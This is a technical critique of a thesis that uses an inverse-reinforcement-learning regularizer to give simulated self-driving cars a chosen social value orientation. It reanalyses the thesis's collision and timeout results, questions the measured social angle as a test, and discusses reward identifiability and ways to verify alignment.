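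The collision rates include drives that timed out, and a car still waiting when time runs out has avoided the dangerous part of the trip. The prosocial learner timed out in 32% of its drives, twice as often as the egoistic one. Excluding timeouts, the egoistic learner crashed in 29 of 84 drives (35%) and the prosocial learner in 23 of 69 (33%). Most of the six-point reduction in collisions therefore comes from drives the prosocial car did not finish. Its passengers would still have to get across at some point, and these figures give little reason to think they would do so more safely.

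The same calculation gives 43% for the baseline, so both learners do better than it when they do cross. This counts in the regularizer's favour, but it isn't visible in the raw collision rates.

The altruistic learner arrives in only 1% of drives. This roughly matches the intended design, because a 90° target gives no weight to arriving, and the altruistic demonstrator never arrives either. But a car can be considerate and still arrive. In *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation*, Crosato, Shum and colleagues (2022) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train cars at five angles from 0° to 80°, for a straight road with one pedestrian. Every car reached the end of the road without a collision in two sets of 1,000 test drives, and cars with higher angles stayed farther from the pedestrian.

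Their task was easier in two ways. A pedestrian eventually finishes crossing, after which the car gains nothing by waiting, whereas new vehicles keep appearing at Koev's intersection. And a car at 80° still gives its own reward a weight of cos 80° ≈ 0.17. Koev tested nothing between 45° and 90°, so the angle at which his cars stop arriving is unknown. Each of his three targets also matches the angle of one of the demonstrators, so there is no direct evidence that the method can produce a car at other angles, such as 60°.

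Crosato and colleagues also had the opposite of Koev's baseline problem. At first all their cars drove aggressively, even with angles close to 90°, because the simulated pedestrian was so cautious that the cars did not learn what they could gain by braking. They solved this by starting the training with a reckless pedestrian. The car's behaviour can therefore depend on the details of training even when a designer puts the angle directly into the reward.

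### Demonstrators that crash

All three of Koev's demonstrators crash in 25 to 29% of their drives, even though they are supposed to teach competent driving. Results from other simulators suggest that so many crashes are avoidable. *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an intersection without signals, with five vehicles and the same 20-second limit as Koev's, where the reference policy avoids a collision in all 4,500 states. In *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection Using Deep Q-Network* (2021), a network of the same general type as Koev's demonstrators avoided collisions in 99% of drives, although it completed only 82 to 85% of them successfully. These simulators differ from Koev's in traffic and rules, so the comparison is rough.

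The small penalty for crashing may be part of the explanation. Koev's collision penalty is only twice his bonus for arriving. In *Self-Awareness Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Road Traffic Junction Driving* (2022), which also uses a simulated intersection, the penalty is five times the bonus.

The altruistic demonstrator crashes as often as the egoistic one, even though it drives at 5.8 km/h and never arrives. Koev does not explain this, but his rewards may be the cause. At 90°, the penalty for the car's own collision has a weight of zero, so only the social reward can discourage a crash. The yielding bonus also applies in the middle of the intersection, so a driver trained on it may well learn to stop where others will hit it.

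### Did the learner combine one driver's manners with everyone's skill?

Koev argues that his method separates skill from manners, citing the prosocial learner, which crashes in 23% of drives compared with 25% for its demonstrator. He attributes the improvement to cautious habits in the altruistic recordings and calls it "direct empirical evidence" for the separation.

This explanation does not fit his table. The altruistic demonstrator crashes in 29% of its drives, more often than the prosocial one, so the learner is unlikely to have learned to avoid collisions from its recordings. The learner crashes less often partly because it runs out of time more often. The improvement disappears when timeouts are excluded, with collision rates of 33% for the learner and 32% for the demonstrator.

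The difference between 23% and 25% is also too small to tell from chance. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, recommend Welch's t-test for comparing two learning programs. It divides the difference between the averages by its estimated uncertainty:

t = (25 − 23) / √(1.5²/5 + 2.5²/5) ≈ 1.5

With five seeds per policy and these standard deviations, t would have to reach about 2.4 to be significant at the 5% level. If the two policies had the same true collision rate, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in six. Detecting a true gap of two points with 80% probability would take roughly 18 seeds per policy.

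Even a result that passes the test can mislead when there are so few runs. Colas and colleagues compared five runs of a program with five other runs of the same program and found a significant difference, with a p-value of 0.031. If Koev's seeds vary only the traffic, retraining could also shift his collision rates by more than two points.

The egoistic learner is, if anything, evidence against the separation of skill from manners. It drives at 20 km/h and arrives in 55% of drives, while its demonstrator drives at 28 km/h and arrives in 70%. Koev attributes the gap to the learner having also seen cooperative and altruistic driving, and to IQ-Learn's penalty on extreme rewards. The first explanation is plausible, but it means that the policy learned the other drivers' manners when it was supposed to learn only their skill. A proper test could measure a skill that has little to do with courtesy,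 such as smooth braking on an empty road, and check whether learners with different targets all acquire it.

### How strong the regularizer has to be

In the 7×7 grid, Koev also tried 13 values of the regularization strength λ from 0 to 5, always with the egoistic target of 0°. Every run starts near the baseline's 152°. The policy stays there up to λ = 0.5. Around 0.7 it begins to change, but slowly and unevenly across runs. From 1.0 upwards it moves reliably to −42°, and beyond 1.5 a larger λ no longer speeds this up.

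Driving performance changes at the same point. The average individual return rises from about −5 to +2, and the social return falls from about +3 to −2. The success rate rises from below 40% to nearly 100%. So for the egoistic target in this grid, a designer only has to make λ large enough, without finding an exact value.

Koev says that the threshold depends on the environment and the dataset, so 1.0 is not a safe value to use for other recordings. He did not repeat the sweep for the other targets or at the intersection. The policy keeps its old behaviour until λ is large enough and then switches to a new one, so his results don't support his description of λ as a way for a designer to choose a point between progress and courtesy.

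The sweep's definition of success also has a problem. Koev counts the training updates a run needs to bring its measured angle within 20° of the target. The target is 0°, but the successful runs end at −42°, outside that range. A run could count as a success just by passing through the range on its way from 152° to −42°.

Elsewhere in the same appendix, Koev calls −42° the target angle. The runs then meet the criterion, but only because the target has become the angle they ended up with. This could be legitimate if −42° were the angle of the exact egoistic policy, which he had computed by value iteration, but he does not report that policy's angle. The sweep establishes that a large enough λ moves the car from never crossing to crossing at full speed, but not that the new behaviour matches the declared angle, which is what an auditor would need to know.

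### The missing test with malicious drivers

Koev writes in his introduction that, besides sorting out a mixture of driving styles, the regularizer is also meant to keep a few malicious recordings in a mostly safe dataset from making the learned policy crash more often. He planned an experiment with such data but ran out of time. As he acknowledges, the egoistic demonstrator is no substitute, because it disrupts others only to get ahead, while a malicious driver would disrupt them on purpose.

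A simple example gives some reason to expect the method to help. Suppose a malicious drive has an individual return of 0 and a social return of −10. At a target of 45°, its score is about −7.1. If we again leave aside IQ-Learn's value term, the preferred reward on its transitions with λ = 1 is (1 − 14.1)/3 ≈ −4.4, so training would push the policy away from such driving.

This only works for harm that the social reward measures. At the intersection, that reward is based on cross-traffic, so a driver who brakes hard to frighten the car behind would lose no reward. If another vehicle were approaching on the crossing road, the driver would even earn the bonus for yielding.

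## What does the measured social angle show?

Koev's check turns a policy's average rewards over many drives into an angle:

α̂ = atan2(mean social reward, mean individual reward)

The measured social angle is the direction from the origin to the point whose coordinates are a policy's average individual and social rewards per drive. It is 45° for a policy that averages 3 points of each reward, and 0° for one with a positive individual average and a social average of zero. Koev calls this angle a "natural verification metric" and expects it to be close to the target angle when training has worked.

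This expectation rests on the assumption that the best possible policy for a 45° target has a measured angle of 45°. Psychologists designed their version of the angle to make this true. It is generally false for driving policies, and the returns Koev reports roughly indicate how far off it is.

### How the angle works in psychology

In 1988, Liebrand and McClintock described the ring measure, a computerized test in which the participant makes 24 choices between two ways of dividing money with another person. In an example from UBC Sauder's *Ring Measure of Social Values*, the participant can either gain $14.50 while the other person loses $3.90, or gain $13.00 while the other person loses $7.00.

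If we plot the participant's money on one axis and the other person's on the second, both options lie about $15 from zero, in directions of about −15° and −28°. The remaining pairs lie around the same circle. Suppose the participant weights their own money by cos φ and the other person's by sin φ. An option in direction θ is then worth

15 cos θ cos φ + 15 sin θ sin φ = 15 cos(θ − φ)

This is largest when θ = φ, so the participant always prefers whichever option is closer to their own angle. Someone at 45° picks the 45° option in both pairs that contain it. When the psychologist adds up all 24 chosen options, the other 22 cancel out and the total points at 45°. The direction of the total gives the weights because every option is equally far from zero.

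The measured angle changes when the options do not cover the circle evenly. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011) introduced a shorter test, the six-question slider measure, in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*. The participant picks a point on a line of possible divisions, and the psychologist computes an angle from the average amounts. A perfect altruist scores about 61° on this test instead of 90°, and a perfect competitor scores −16° instead of −45°.

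Murphy and colleagues do not treat these differences as participant errors. They calculate in advance what each ideal type would score and set the boundaries between types halfway between those scores. Anyone above about 57° counts as an altruist.

### Why driving is different

In the toy intersection from the beginning, if the first car goes, it earns 6 and the second car earns 2. If the first car waits, it earns 4 and the second car earns 6. An egoistic driver, with an intended angle of 0°, does best by going, but its measured angle is 18°. Every driver with an intended angle between 27° and 90° waits and has a measured angle of 56°.

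The same thing happens with more outcomes. Each policy is a point on the graph of average individual and social reward, and the traffic, the road and the reward definitions determine which points a car can reach. The best policy for a target α is the reachable point farthest out in direction α. The measured angle is the direction from zero to that point. The two directions are the same for every α if the outer edge of the reachable points is a circle centred on zero, but there is no reason to expect traffic to produce one.

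The angle also depends on where zero is set. Murphy and colleagues subtract 50 from both averages before computing the angle because their circle is centred on 50 units of money for each person, but driving rewards have no such natural centre.

### What the demonstrators measure

The three demonstrators at the intersection learned directly from the declared score, so they are the closest thing Koev has to correct answers for his three targets. He does not report their measured angles, but we can calculate them from the average returns in his appendix, which also gives returns under the older definition of social reward.

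| Demonstrator | Angle used in training | Calculated angle, Koev's social reward | Calculated angle, older social reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | 0° | −16° | 41° |
| Prosocial | 45° | 8° | 61° |
| Altruistic | 90° | 90° | 79° |

The prosocial demonstrator's measured social angle is 37° from its target. With Koev's tolerance of 20°, the demonstrator would fail a test for a prosocial car and pass one for an egoistic car. Under the older definition, the egoistic demonstrator would pass the test for a prosocial car.

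Yet the prosocial demonstrator is the right choice of the three for a 45° target, because it scores highest for every target from about 40° to 77°. Its measured angle of 8° is far outside that range, and at a target of 8° it would score 4.9, below the egoistic demonstrator's 6.8. The measured angle is therefore a poor guide to which weights a policy suits.

Where zero sits on the social reward scale explains part of the mismatch. Adding 3 points of social reward to every drive would give no policy a reason to change, since the bonus is the same whatever the car does. But it would raise the prosocial demonstrator's measured angle from 8° to 37°, and the egoistic demonstrator's from −16° to 8°.

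These figures come from only three policies, and a neural network trained by trial and error may fall well short of the best policy for its target. The returns are averages over the dataset, possibly with later rewards discounted, whereas the test uses totals from new drives. The demonstrators' individual returns also differ between the two definitions, so the last two columns may not describe the same drives. The angles are too rough for calibration, but the geometric problem would remain even if the demonstrators were perfect.

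The demonstrators' measured angles also change how the learners' results look. The egoistic learner's 0° appeared to be the only exact match at the intersection, but it is probably a moderate miss. If the egoistic demonstrator measures −16° and the prosocial one 8°, the halfway rule of Murphy and colleagues would put the boundary at −4°, with the egoistic learner on the prosocial side. Its driving supports this, because its average speed and the share of time it spends stopped are both closer to the prosocial demonstrator's.

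The prosocial learner's measured angle was 30°, which is closer to 45° than the angle measured for the demonstrator trained on the 45° score. If the test were valid, this would mean the learner had learned the target better than a policy trained on it directly.

### A high angle can come from lack of progress

The prosocial and altruistic demonstrators have nearly the same social return, but Koev's appendix shows that their individual returns differ by 1.93 standard deviations. So the altruistic demonstrator's much higher angle is mostly due to its lower individual return. If it kept its own social return but had the prosocial demonstrator's individual return, its angle would be about 20° instead of 90°.

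This also explains angles above 90°, such as the altruistic learner's 131°. A stationary car loses 0.15 points of individual reward every second and another 0.5 if time runs out, so a car that waits long enough has a negative average individual reward. Any positive average social reward then gives an angle above 90°. Interpreting 131° as a pair of weights would imply that the car puts a negative weight on its own reward. No designer specified that, and nothing suggests that the car learned it.

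### How many drives does the test need?

Even if the angle measured the right thing, a tester would have to estimate it from a limited number of drives. Let E and S be a policy's average individual and social returns, σ_E and σ_S their standard deviations across drives, and n the number of drives. The delta method, a standard approximation for quantities calculated from averages, gives the standard error of α̂ in radians as

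√(E²σ_S² + S²σ_E²) / ((E² + S²) √n)

This version ignores any correlation between the two returns in a drive. For the prosocial demonstrator, Koev reports an individual return of 4.88 ± 3.44 and a social return of 0.68 ± 6.75, which give a standard error of about 78° divided by √n. A 95% confidence interval of ±5° therefore requires roughly 930 drives, while 100 drives would give ±15°. Depending on the correlation, the number of drives required for ±5° could be anywhere between about 800 and 1,070.

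The other two demonstrators need fewer drives, about 210 for the egoistic one and 150 for the altruistic one. The prosocial driver, the kind a designer is most likely to want, is harder to measure because its social return varies so much from drive to drive.

Koev gives no margin of error for his angles, but his collision and arrival rates vary across seeds about as much as chance would produce with 200 drives per seed, or 1,000 in total. If he used about that many, the margin for a policy as variable as the prosocial demonstrator would be about ±5°, and the 15° between the prosocial learner and its target would be a real difference. But more drives would only make the measured angle more precise, and even the correct policy may not have the target angle.

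### What the averages hide

Suppose a cautious car collects an individual return of 5 and a social return of 1 in every drive. A reckless car collects 6 and 2 in four drives out of five. In the fifth, it earns some reward before crashing and ends with 1 and −3. The reckless car's averages are also 5 and 1, so both cars have a measured social angle of 11° despite the crashes.

Good and bad behaviour can also cancel out within a single drive. In Koev's social reward, a car gains 0.2 points per second for standing still near a neighbour and loses at most 1 point per second for making a neighbour brake hard. If a car waited at the line near a neighbour for five seconds and then pulled out in front of that neighbour, forcing one second of hard braking, its social reward would be about zero, even though the neighbour would probably object.

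The angle also doesn't depend on the overall size of the returns. A car with average returns of 5 and 1 has the same angle as one with average returns of 0.5 and 0.1, even though the second car's returns are a tenth as large.

### Regret and target range

Two other checks use the same averages but ask how good the policy is for the declared target. One is regret. A policy's score under a target α is

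J = E cos α + S sin α

and its regret is the highest score any policy could achieve, minus J. A regret of zero means that no policy does better under the declared target.

An artificial policy shows how regret and the measured angle can lead to different conclusions. Before each drive, it randomly picks a demonstrator to follow, choosing the altruistic one 71% of the time and the prosocial one otherwise. Its average individual and social returns are both about 1.44, so its measured angle is exactly 45°. But the altruistic demonstrator never reaches its destination and the prosocial one does in 54% of its drives, so the artificial policy would arrive about 16% of the time. The table gives regret relative to the best of the three demonstrators, again calculated from Koev's averages.

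| Policy | Measured angle | Regret at 0° | Regret at 45° | Regret at 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic demonstrator | −16° | 0 | 0.30 | 3.76 |
| Prosocial demonstrator | 8° | 2.25 | 0 | 1.08 |
| Altruistic demonstrator | 90° | 7.12 | 2.68 | 0 |
| Random mixture | 45° | 5.69 | 1.89 | 0.32 |

The mixture's measured angle matches the 45° target exactly, but the mixture earns only about half the prosocial demonstrator's score. If regulators used the angle as a test, a developer could bring a prosocial car closer to 45° by making it arrive less often.

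Regret is hard to measure because it requires knowing the highest achievable score. In the 7×7 grid, value iteration could compute this score exactly. At the intersection, a tester would have to train several policies directly on the declared score and use the best one as the benchmark. The true optimum may be higher, in which case the benchmark underestimates regret. A large measured regret is therefore good evidence of failure, but a small one is weaker evidence of success.

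Small regrets, such as the egoistic demonstrator's 0.30 at 45°, are also hard to detect. With returns this variable, a tester would need around 3,900 drives of each policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running both policies in the same simulated traffic may reduce this number, because some of the variation would cancel out. Even if the difference were detected, an auditor who tolerated a regret of 0.5 would approve the egoistic car as prosocial.

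The other check is the target range, meaning all the targets for which no policy in a comparison set scores higher than the policy under test. To find an edge of the range, we look for the angle at which two policies tie:

tan α = (E₁ − E₂) / (S₂ − S₁)

For the egoistic and prosocial demonstrators, this ratio is (7.13 − 4.88) / (0.68 + 2.00) ≈ 0.84, which gives an angle of 40°. For the prosocial and altruistic demonstrators, it is 4.87 / 1.08 ≈ 4.5, which gives 77°. The prosocial demonstrator passes because the declared target of 45° lies between these two angles. The random mixture ties for first place at a target of 77° and loses at every other target.

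A range gives a designer more information than a single angle. Here, 45° is close to the lower edge of 40°, so a slightly lower target would have favoured the egoistic car. The edges are also uncertain: with 930 drives of each policy, the lower one would have a margin of about ±7°, so the tester could not be sure that 45° lies inside the range. Adding better policies to the comparison set can only narrow the range or eliminate it.

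Neither check depends on where zero lies, because both compare one policy with another. Research on estimating human drivers' angles also relies on comparison. As described earlier, Schwarting and colleagues look for the angle whose predicted path best matches the observed one. Le and Malikopoulos (2022), in *A Cooperative Optimal Control Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, compare a driver's average egoistic and cooperative costs with the averages expected at each candidate angle, and adjust the angle until the two match. They tested this only in simulated merging. An auditor with a model of how drivers at different angles behave could estimate the car's angle in the same way.

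Regret and target range still cannot distinguish the reckless car from the cautious one, because both cars have the same averages and therefore the same score under every target. A tester has to report collisions separately, and needs methods other than counting for the rarest ones. Like the angle, the two checks miss anything the hand-written rewards leave out.

### Measuring social driving in other ways

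An auditor who wants to know whether the hand-written social reward captures social driving needs a measure that does not depend on it. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, define courtesy as leaving the other driver's plans unchanged. They predict the probabilities of the other car's actions twice, once with the first car present and once as if it were not there. The courtesy score is

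exp(−D)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose a driver alone on the road would keep going with a probability of 90% and brake with a probability of 10%. If our car waits and these become 85% and 15%, the score is about 0.99. If it pulls out and they become 30% and 70%, the score drops to about 0.45.

Koev's "counterfactually inspired" reward leaves out this comparison, which can change how a manoeuvre is judged. In simulated roundabout merges, the courteous car of Wang and colleagues braked when the other car was ahead, but when it was ahead, it sped up to leave more room behind it. Koev's yielding bonus rewards a car for being slow whenever a neighbour is close, even when it would be more considerate to get out of the way. The courteous cars also kept a larger average distance than egoistic ones (10.3 metres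 against 8.7), and the interaction took slightly less time (4.4 seconds against 4.6).

Wang and colleagues then tested the measure on recordings of 219 pairs of human drivers at three roundabouts, two in the United States and one in Germany. They estimated the weight each driver gave to egoism, courtesy and "confidence", a preference for making the other car predictable, and used these weights to reconstruct the driver's path. The error was 19% lower than with a model that assumed pure egoism for drivers entering the roundabout, but only 3% lower for drivers already inside.

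For the drivers the model classed as strongly courteous, the error fell by 60%. This reduction is less impressive than it looks because the same model selected those drivers, so we would expect a courtesy model to describe them better than an egoistic one.

The courtesy score may count obeying the law at a stop sign as kindness. In the recordings, courtesy was the dominant motive 49% of the time among drivers entering the American roundabout with stop signs, and 31% at the one with yield signs. The German figure was 14%, but it comes from only 26 pairs at one roundabout, which is too few to say much about German drivers.

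An auditor could apply the courtesy score to a learned policy without using Koev's rewards, but would need a good model of how other drivers behave. A car that stays far away from everyone gets a perfect score, which is a weakness Koev tried to avoid. The auditor would therefore have to restrict the test to situations in which the cars compete for the same space.

Another candidate is feasible action-space reduction, which Koev mentions among measures of causal responsibility. It measures how far one road user's action restricts another's options. Suppose an approaching driver could safely stop, drive slowly or drive fast, and after our car pulls out only stopping is safe. The driver has lost two of three options. Unlike a measure of speed loss, this would count the restriction even if the driver had been about to stop anyway. Koev objects that such measures describe what a car should not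 do and miss positive social intentions. This is a fair objection to using one as the whole social reward, but an audit would still benefit from knowing how often a car restricts other people's options. Koev also suggests such measures as a future basis for the social reward, because they might remove the need to design a new reward for each type of road.

Human ratings would be the most direct test. People could watch recorded drives, or drive against the policy in a simulator, and judge how considerate the car was without knowing its target. They might notice things that no formula includes, such as a car creeping forward while a pedestrian decides whether to cross. Ratings are noisy, which is one reason Koev gives for using artificial drivers with known preferences, but a tester could measure the noise by asking raters to judge the same drives twice. Murphy and colleagues checked their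 measures of social angle in a similar way, giving people the same tests twice, about a week or two apart. The two sets of angles had a correlation of 0.92 for the slider measure but only 0.60 for the ring measure.

Psychologists also check how their tests score random answers. *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives*, an independent study, confirmed that the slider measure is the most repeatable of three tests but found that it classifies random answers as some types more often than others. Measures of social driving need the same check. If a car that picks its speeds at random is scored as prosocial, the same score for a trained car is weak evidence that it learned to be prosocial.

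A reliable measurement in one setting may still predict little about another. When Murphy and colleagues had 100 people take the slider test and then play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, the correlation between a person's angle and their cooperation was only 0.24, so the angle accounted for about 6% of the variation in cooperation. The study tested people rather than driving policies, and a single choice in a game is noisy. Even so, an auditor who has measured a car's social behaviour at intersections would need to measure it again on motorway ramps before drawing conclusions about how it merges.

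## Can the learned reward be checked instead of the behaviour?

Measuring behaviour means running the policy, and the results apply only to the kind of traffic in which it ran. As noted earlier, two rewards that both make a car slow at an intersection can lead to different behaviour once the other car has stopped. An auditor who could read the learned reward could, it seems, predict that behaviour without testing it.

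The learned reward is hard to check because many different rewards fit the same behaviour, even though anyone who has an IQ-Learn network can compute its implicit reward for any action in any state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this problem back to the 2000 paper in which Ng and Russell introduced IRL.

### Two rewards for one policy

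An IQ-Learn policy depends only on the differences between the Q-values in a state. Suppose we add some number h(s) to the Q-value of every action in state s. Every exp(Q/τ) in the policy formula grows by the same factor, which cancels, so the action probabilities stay the same. The soft value V(s) rises by h(s), and the implicit reward becomes

r_new(s, a) = Q(s, a) + h(s) − γ[V(s′) + h(s′)] = r(s, a) + h(s) − γh(s′)

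Researchers call this kind of change potential shaping. The number h(s) can be anything in any state, except at the end of a drive, where it is zero.

For example, a car at the line finds either another car close or a clear road. Going ends the drive. Stopping lets the other car pass, so the road is clear one second later. With another car close, the Q-values are 3 for stopping and 2 for going. On a clear road, they are 2 for stopping and 4 for going. With γ = 0.99 and τ = 1, these values give reward A in the table. Subtracting 4 from both clear-road Q-values gives reward B.

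| Situation and action | Probability | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other car close, stop | 73% | −1.09 | 2.87 |
| Other car close, go | 27% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Road clear, stop | 12% | −2.09 | −2.13 |
| Road clear, go | 88% | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Rewards A and B produce the same policy, but an auditor who saw only reward A might call the car pushy, while one who saw only reward B might call it courteous. Under reward A, the car loses 1.09 by stopping for another car and gains 2 by pulling out. If it stops, however, it also gains 4 one second later, for a discounted total of −1.09 + 0.99 × 4 = 2.87. Under reward B, it gains the 2.87 as soon as it stops and nothing afterwards.

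Comparing two actions in the same state avoids the ambiguity. With another car close, Q(stop) − Q(go) is 1 for both rewards. But at this temperature, that difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability of stopping to its probability of going, so it adds no information beyond the policy itself.

The same is true of the implicit reward as a whole. IQ-Learn computes the reward from Q, using a formula that makes the policy exactly soft-optimal for that reward in the traffic used to compute it. This holds even for an untrained network with random weights. If the network's Q-values are wrong for a rare arrangement of vehicles, the implicit reward is wrong there too, so checking whether the car acts on that reward cannot reveal the error.

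### What the demonstrations determine

Skalse and Abate prove that if two rewards have the same soft-optimal policy, they can differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Suppose that when the car pulls out, the neighbour brakes in time in nine cases out of ten. A reward of −1 whatever happens has the same average as a reward of 0 when the neighbour brakes in time and −10 when it doesn't, so both lead to the same policy.

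This also makes any single value of the implicit reward unreliable, because Koev's formula uses whichever next state occurred. In the example, stopping has an implicit reward of −1.09 if the road clears, but the same Q-values give 3 − 0.99 × 3.31 = −0.28 if a second car appears. An auditor has to average over many next states before interpreting the implicit reward.

The remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the traffic and the discount factor stay the same, because all the remaining rewards rank every policy in the same order. An auditor could in principle use any of them to compare policies in the training simulator. But the rewards are not guaranteed to agree when traffic responds differently, which is where a prediction from the reward would have been most useful.

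### What the social target settles

Koev claims that his regularizer selects among the rewards that adequately explain the data. This can only be true if "adequately" is a loose standard. With enough data, all the rewards that fully explain the pooled recordings give the same policy, such as the one that stops two thirds of the time, so a regularizer that only chose among them would not change how the car drives.

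Koev's policies for 0°, 45° and 90° drive differently, so at most one can fit the recordings exactly. The regularizer must have pulled the others away from the recordings, which therefore provide no evidence that the target is right. The social score determines which style the car should learn, and the designer assumes that the score describes a good style.

To check that assumption, an auditor would have to examine the two hand-written rewards. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), a dissertation, cites eight sanity checks that other researchers have proposed for hand-written driving rewards. An auditor could apply such checks before training.

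The regularizer can also make the learned reward look more social without making the car behave more socially. Suppose the target for stopping near another car is 2. Koev's added loss on that transition is (−1.09 − 2)² ≈ 9.5 under reward A and (2.87 − 2)² ≈ 0.8 under reward B. Moving from A to B could therefore cut this part of the loss by more than 90% without making the car yield more often. The move also changes the rewards on the clear road, so the rest of the loss may prevent it. Still, a small added loss is not evidence that the policy has moved towards the target.

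### When the demonstrators do not fit the model

All of this assumes that the demonstrators choose actions soft-optimally. Skalse and Abate also find that if the inferred reward has to rank all policies correctly, the only departure from this model that IRL can tolerate is a wrong temperature. Other departures can produce a wrong ranking.

Another difference from the model is that Koev's recordings come from three drivers with three different rewards. In the 7×7 grid, he also computed the drivers' policies by value iteration, which finds the best action instead of spreading probability over several. The learned reward therefore might not rank policies the way any of the three drivers would.

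A wrong discount factor can cause large errors even if it is only slightly wrong. Suppose the method assumes 0.99 but the driver's true discount factor is 0.98. The shaping term that the method treats as harmless is

h(s) − 0.99h(s′) = [h(s) − 0.98h(s′)] − 0.01h(s′)

The part in square brackets is harmless for this driver, but −0.01h(s′) is an extra reward for reaching state s′. If h is −1,000 on a clear road, the driver gets 10 extra points for every step that ends there. The extra reward can be arbitrarily large because h can be, however close the two discount factors are.

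This is a worst case, and IQ-Learn's penalty on large rewards makes such extreme values unlikely. Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny errors in the observed policy can lead to large errors in the reward, but their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which they consider unlikely in practice.

The discount factor is still a problem for recordings of human drivers. Koev could choose the discount factor of his artificial drivers, but nobody knows the right one for a human. Behavioural research that Skalse and Abate cite suggests that people do not discount the future at a constant rate.

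### Measuring the distance between two rewards

To compare the learned reward with the declared score, an auditor needs a measure that treats rewards A and B as identical. The ordinary squared distance, which Koev's added loss uses, treats them as different. It also treats a reward and its double as different, although both rank all policies in the same order. Under the same measure, a very small reward is close to its own negative, although the two rank policies in opposite orders.

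Skalse and Abate use a family of distances called STARC, for "standardised reward comparison". One version starts with an arbitrary reference policy and replaces each reward with

r(s, a) − V_ref(s) + γV_ref(s′)

averaged over the possible next states. V_ref is the ordinary expected return of the reference policy. The result is how much the car gains or loses by taking action a once and then following the reference policy, compared with following it from the start.

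If the reference policy always goes, the new value for going is zero in both situations. The new value for stopping is 0.87 when another car is close and −2.13 when the road is clear under both A and B, so the two rewards are now identical. The next step divides all the values by their overall size, so doubling a reward makes no difference. The STARC distance is half the ordinary distance between two such sets of values. It is 0 for two rewards that rank all policies in the same order and 1 for a reward and its negative.

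We can compare the learned reward with a declared score at 45°. In the earlier example, with a neighbour close, the scores were 0.04 for stopping and −0.18 for going. On a clear road, with the same assumed progress, the scores would be −0.11 for stopping and 0.53 for going. After the first step, the values for stopping are 0.74 with a neighbour close and −0.11 on a clear road. The distance from the learned reward is 0.49.

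This is a large distance for two rewards that favour the same action in both situations, but they rank the two possible mistakes in opposite order. The declared score penalises failing to yield nearly seven times as heavily as waiting an extra second on a clear road, whereas the learned reward penalises the extra second more than twice as heavily as failing to yield. An auditor who checked only the preferred action in each situation would miss this difference.

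A small STARC distance guarantees low regret relative to the difference between the best and worst possible scores. A large distance means that some choice between policies would lead to high regret. The exact bounds depend on the environment. An older distance, EPIC, also limits regret, but Skalse and Abate say its guarantees are much weaker.

This would be difficult to apply to Koev's intersection. The proofs assume a finite number of states, while most of his policy's inputs are continuous. A tester could estimate the distance from a sample of transitions, but the sample might miss the situations where the two rewards differ most.

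### Small errors can reverse a choice

Suppose the true score is 1.00 for waiting and 0.90 for going. If the learned reward scores waiting 0.06 too low and going 0.06 too high, the scores become 0.94 and 0.96, and the car goes instead of waiting. Each error is smaller than the 0.10 gap between the true scores, but the errors are in opposite directions, so they add up to 0.12 and reverse the ranking. If both scores were too high by the same amount, the car would still wait, however large the error.

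The wrong choice loses only 0.10 here, but errors in rare situations can lose far more. Suppose a learned reward is correct except that it scores one dangerous manoeuvre 10 points too high. If the manoeuvre makes up one in 10,000 demonstrated transitions, the average squared error is 100/10,000 = 0.01. A policy trained on this reward could perform the manoeuvre in every drive, even though an auditor might consider such a small error excellent. Koev's added loss has the same weakness, because it also averages over the demonstrated transitions.

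Skalse and Abate cite an earlier proof that two rewards either rank all policies the same way or disagree about which of at least two policies is better. The only exception is a reward that gives every policy the same score. So even if the learned reward is close to the declared score, an auditor has to find out how much their disagreements could lower the declared score, unless the two rank policies identically.

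### A test with a few well-chosen questions

An auditor may not need to know the learned reward if a few questions can show whether it leads to the right behaviour. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare this to a driving test. They call a policy aligned if, from every state, its expected return under the tester's reward is within a chosen margin of the best possible. This is stricter than requiring low average regret over whole drives, because an average can hide poor decisions in rare states.

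The toy intersection, where a car with a target of 45° should wait, shows how they build the test. If the car puts a weight of w₁ on its own reward and w₂ on the other driver's, it will wait when

4w₁ + 6w₂ > 6w₁ + 2w₂, or −2w₁ + 4w₂ > 0

On a graph of w₁ and w₂, all the weights that pass lie on one side of a line. With more than two weights, the weights that pass lie in a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. Every situation adds one such condition for each wrong action, and a car is aligned if its weights meet all of them.

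Now suppose the other car is farther away, so that going gives the two drivers 6 and 5 points instead of 6 and 2, while waiting still gives 4 and 6. A car at 45° should now go. It will if 2w₁ − w₂ > 0, which requires an angle below 63°, while the first situation required an angle above 27°. In a third situation, going gives 6 and 0 and waiting gives 4 and 6, so the car should wait, which requires an angle above 18°. Any car that passes the first question also passes this one, so the tester can drop the third question. Brown and colleagues remove such redundant questions by linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear conditions.

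Exact verification is provably possible if the tester can query the reward weights, samples of the reward, the values of states and actions, or which of two drives the car ranks higher. It is impossible if the tester can only query what the car would do in a given state, because a car that randomizes might choose the right action once and a different one the next time.

In small gridworlds, tests that used the robot's reward weights or its comparisons between routes were always correct. In one of these worlds, an island surrounded by water, two comparisons were enough. They checked that the robot preferred reaching its goal to wandering on land, and crossing land to crossing water. The best test that used only actions was nearly perfect. It checked the robot's choices along routes selected to reveal as much as possible about its reward.

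Brown and colleagues also tried the method in a driving simulator, with a tester who could not write down a reward but could say which of two drives was better. When a program acted as the tester, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them used six of the 100 comparisons the program had made. In a first pilot that used comparisons made by people, accuracy was 72%.

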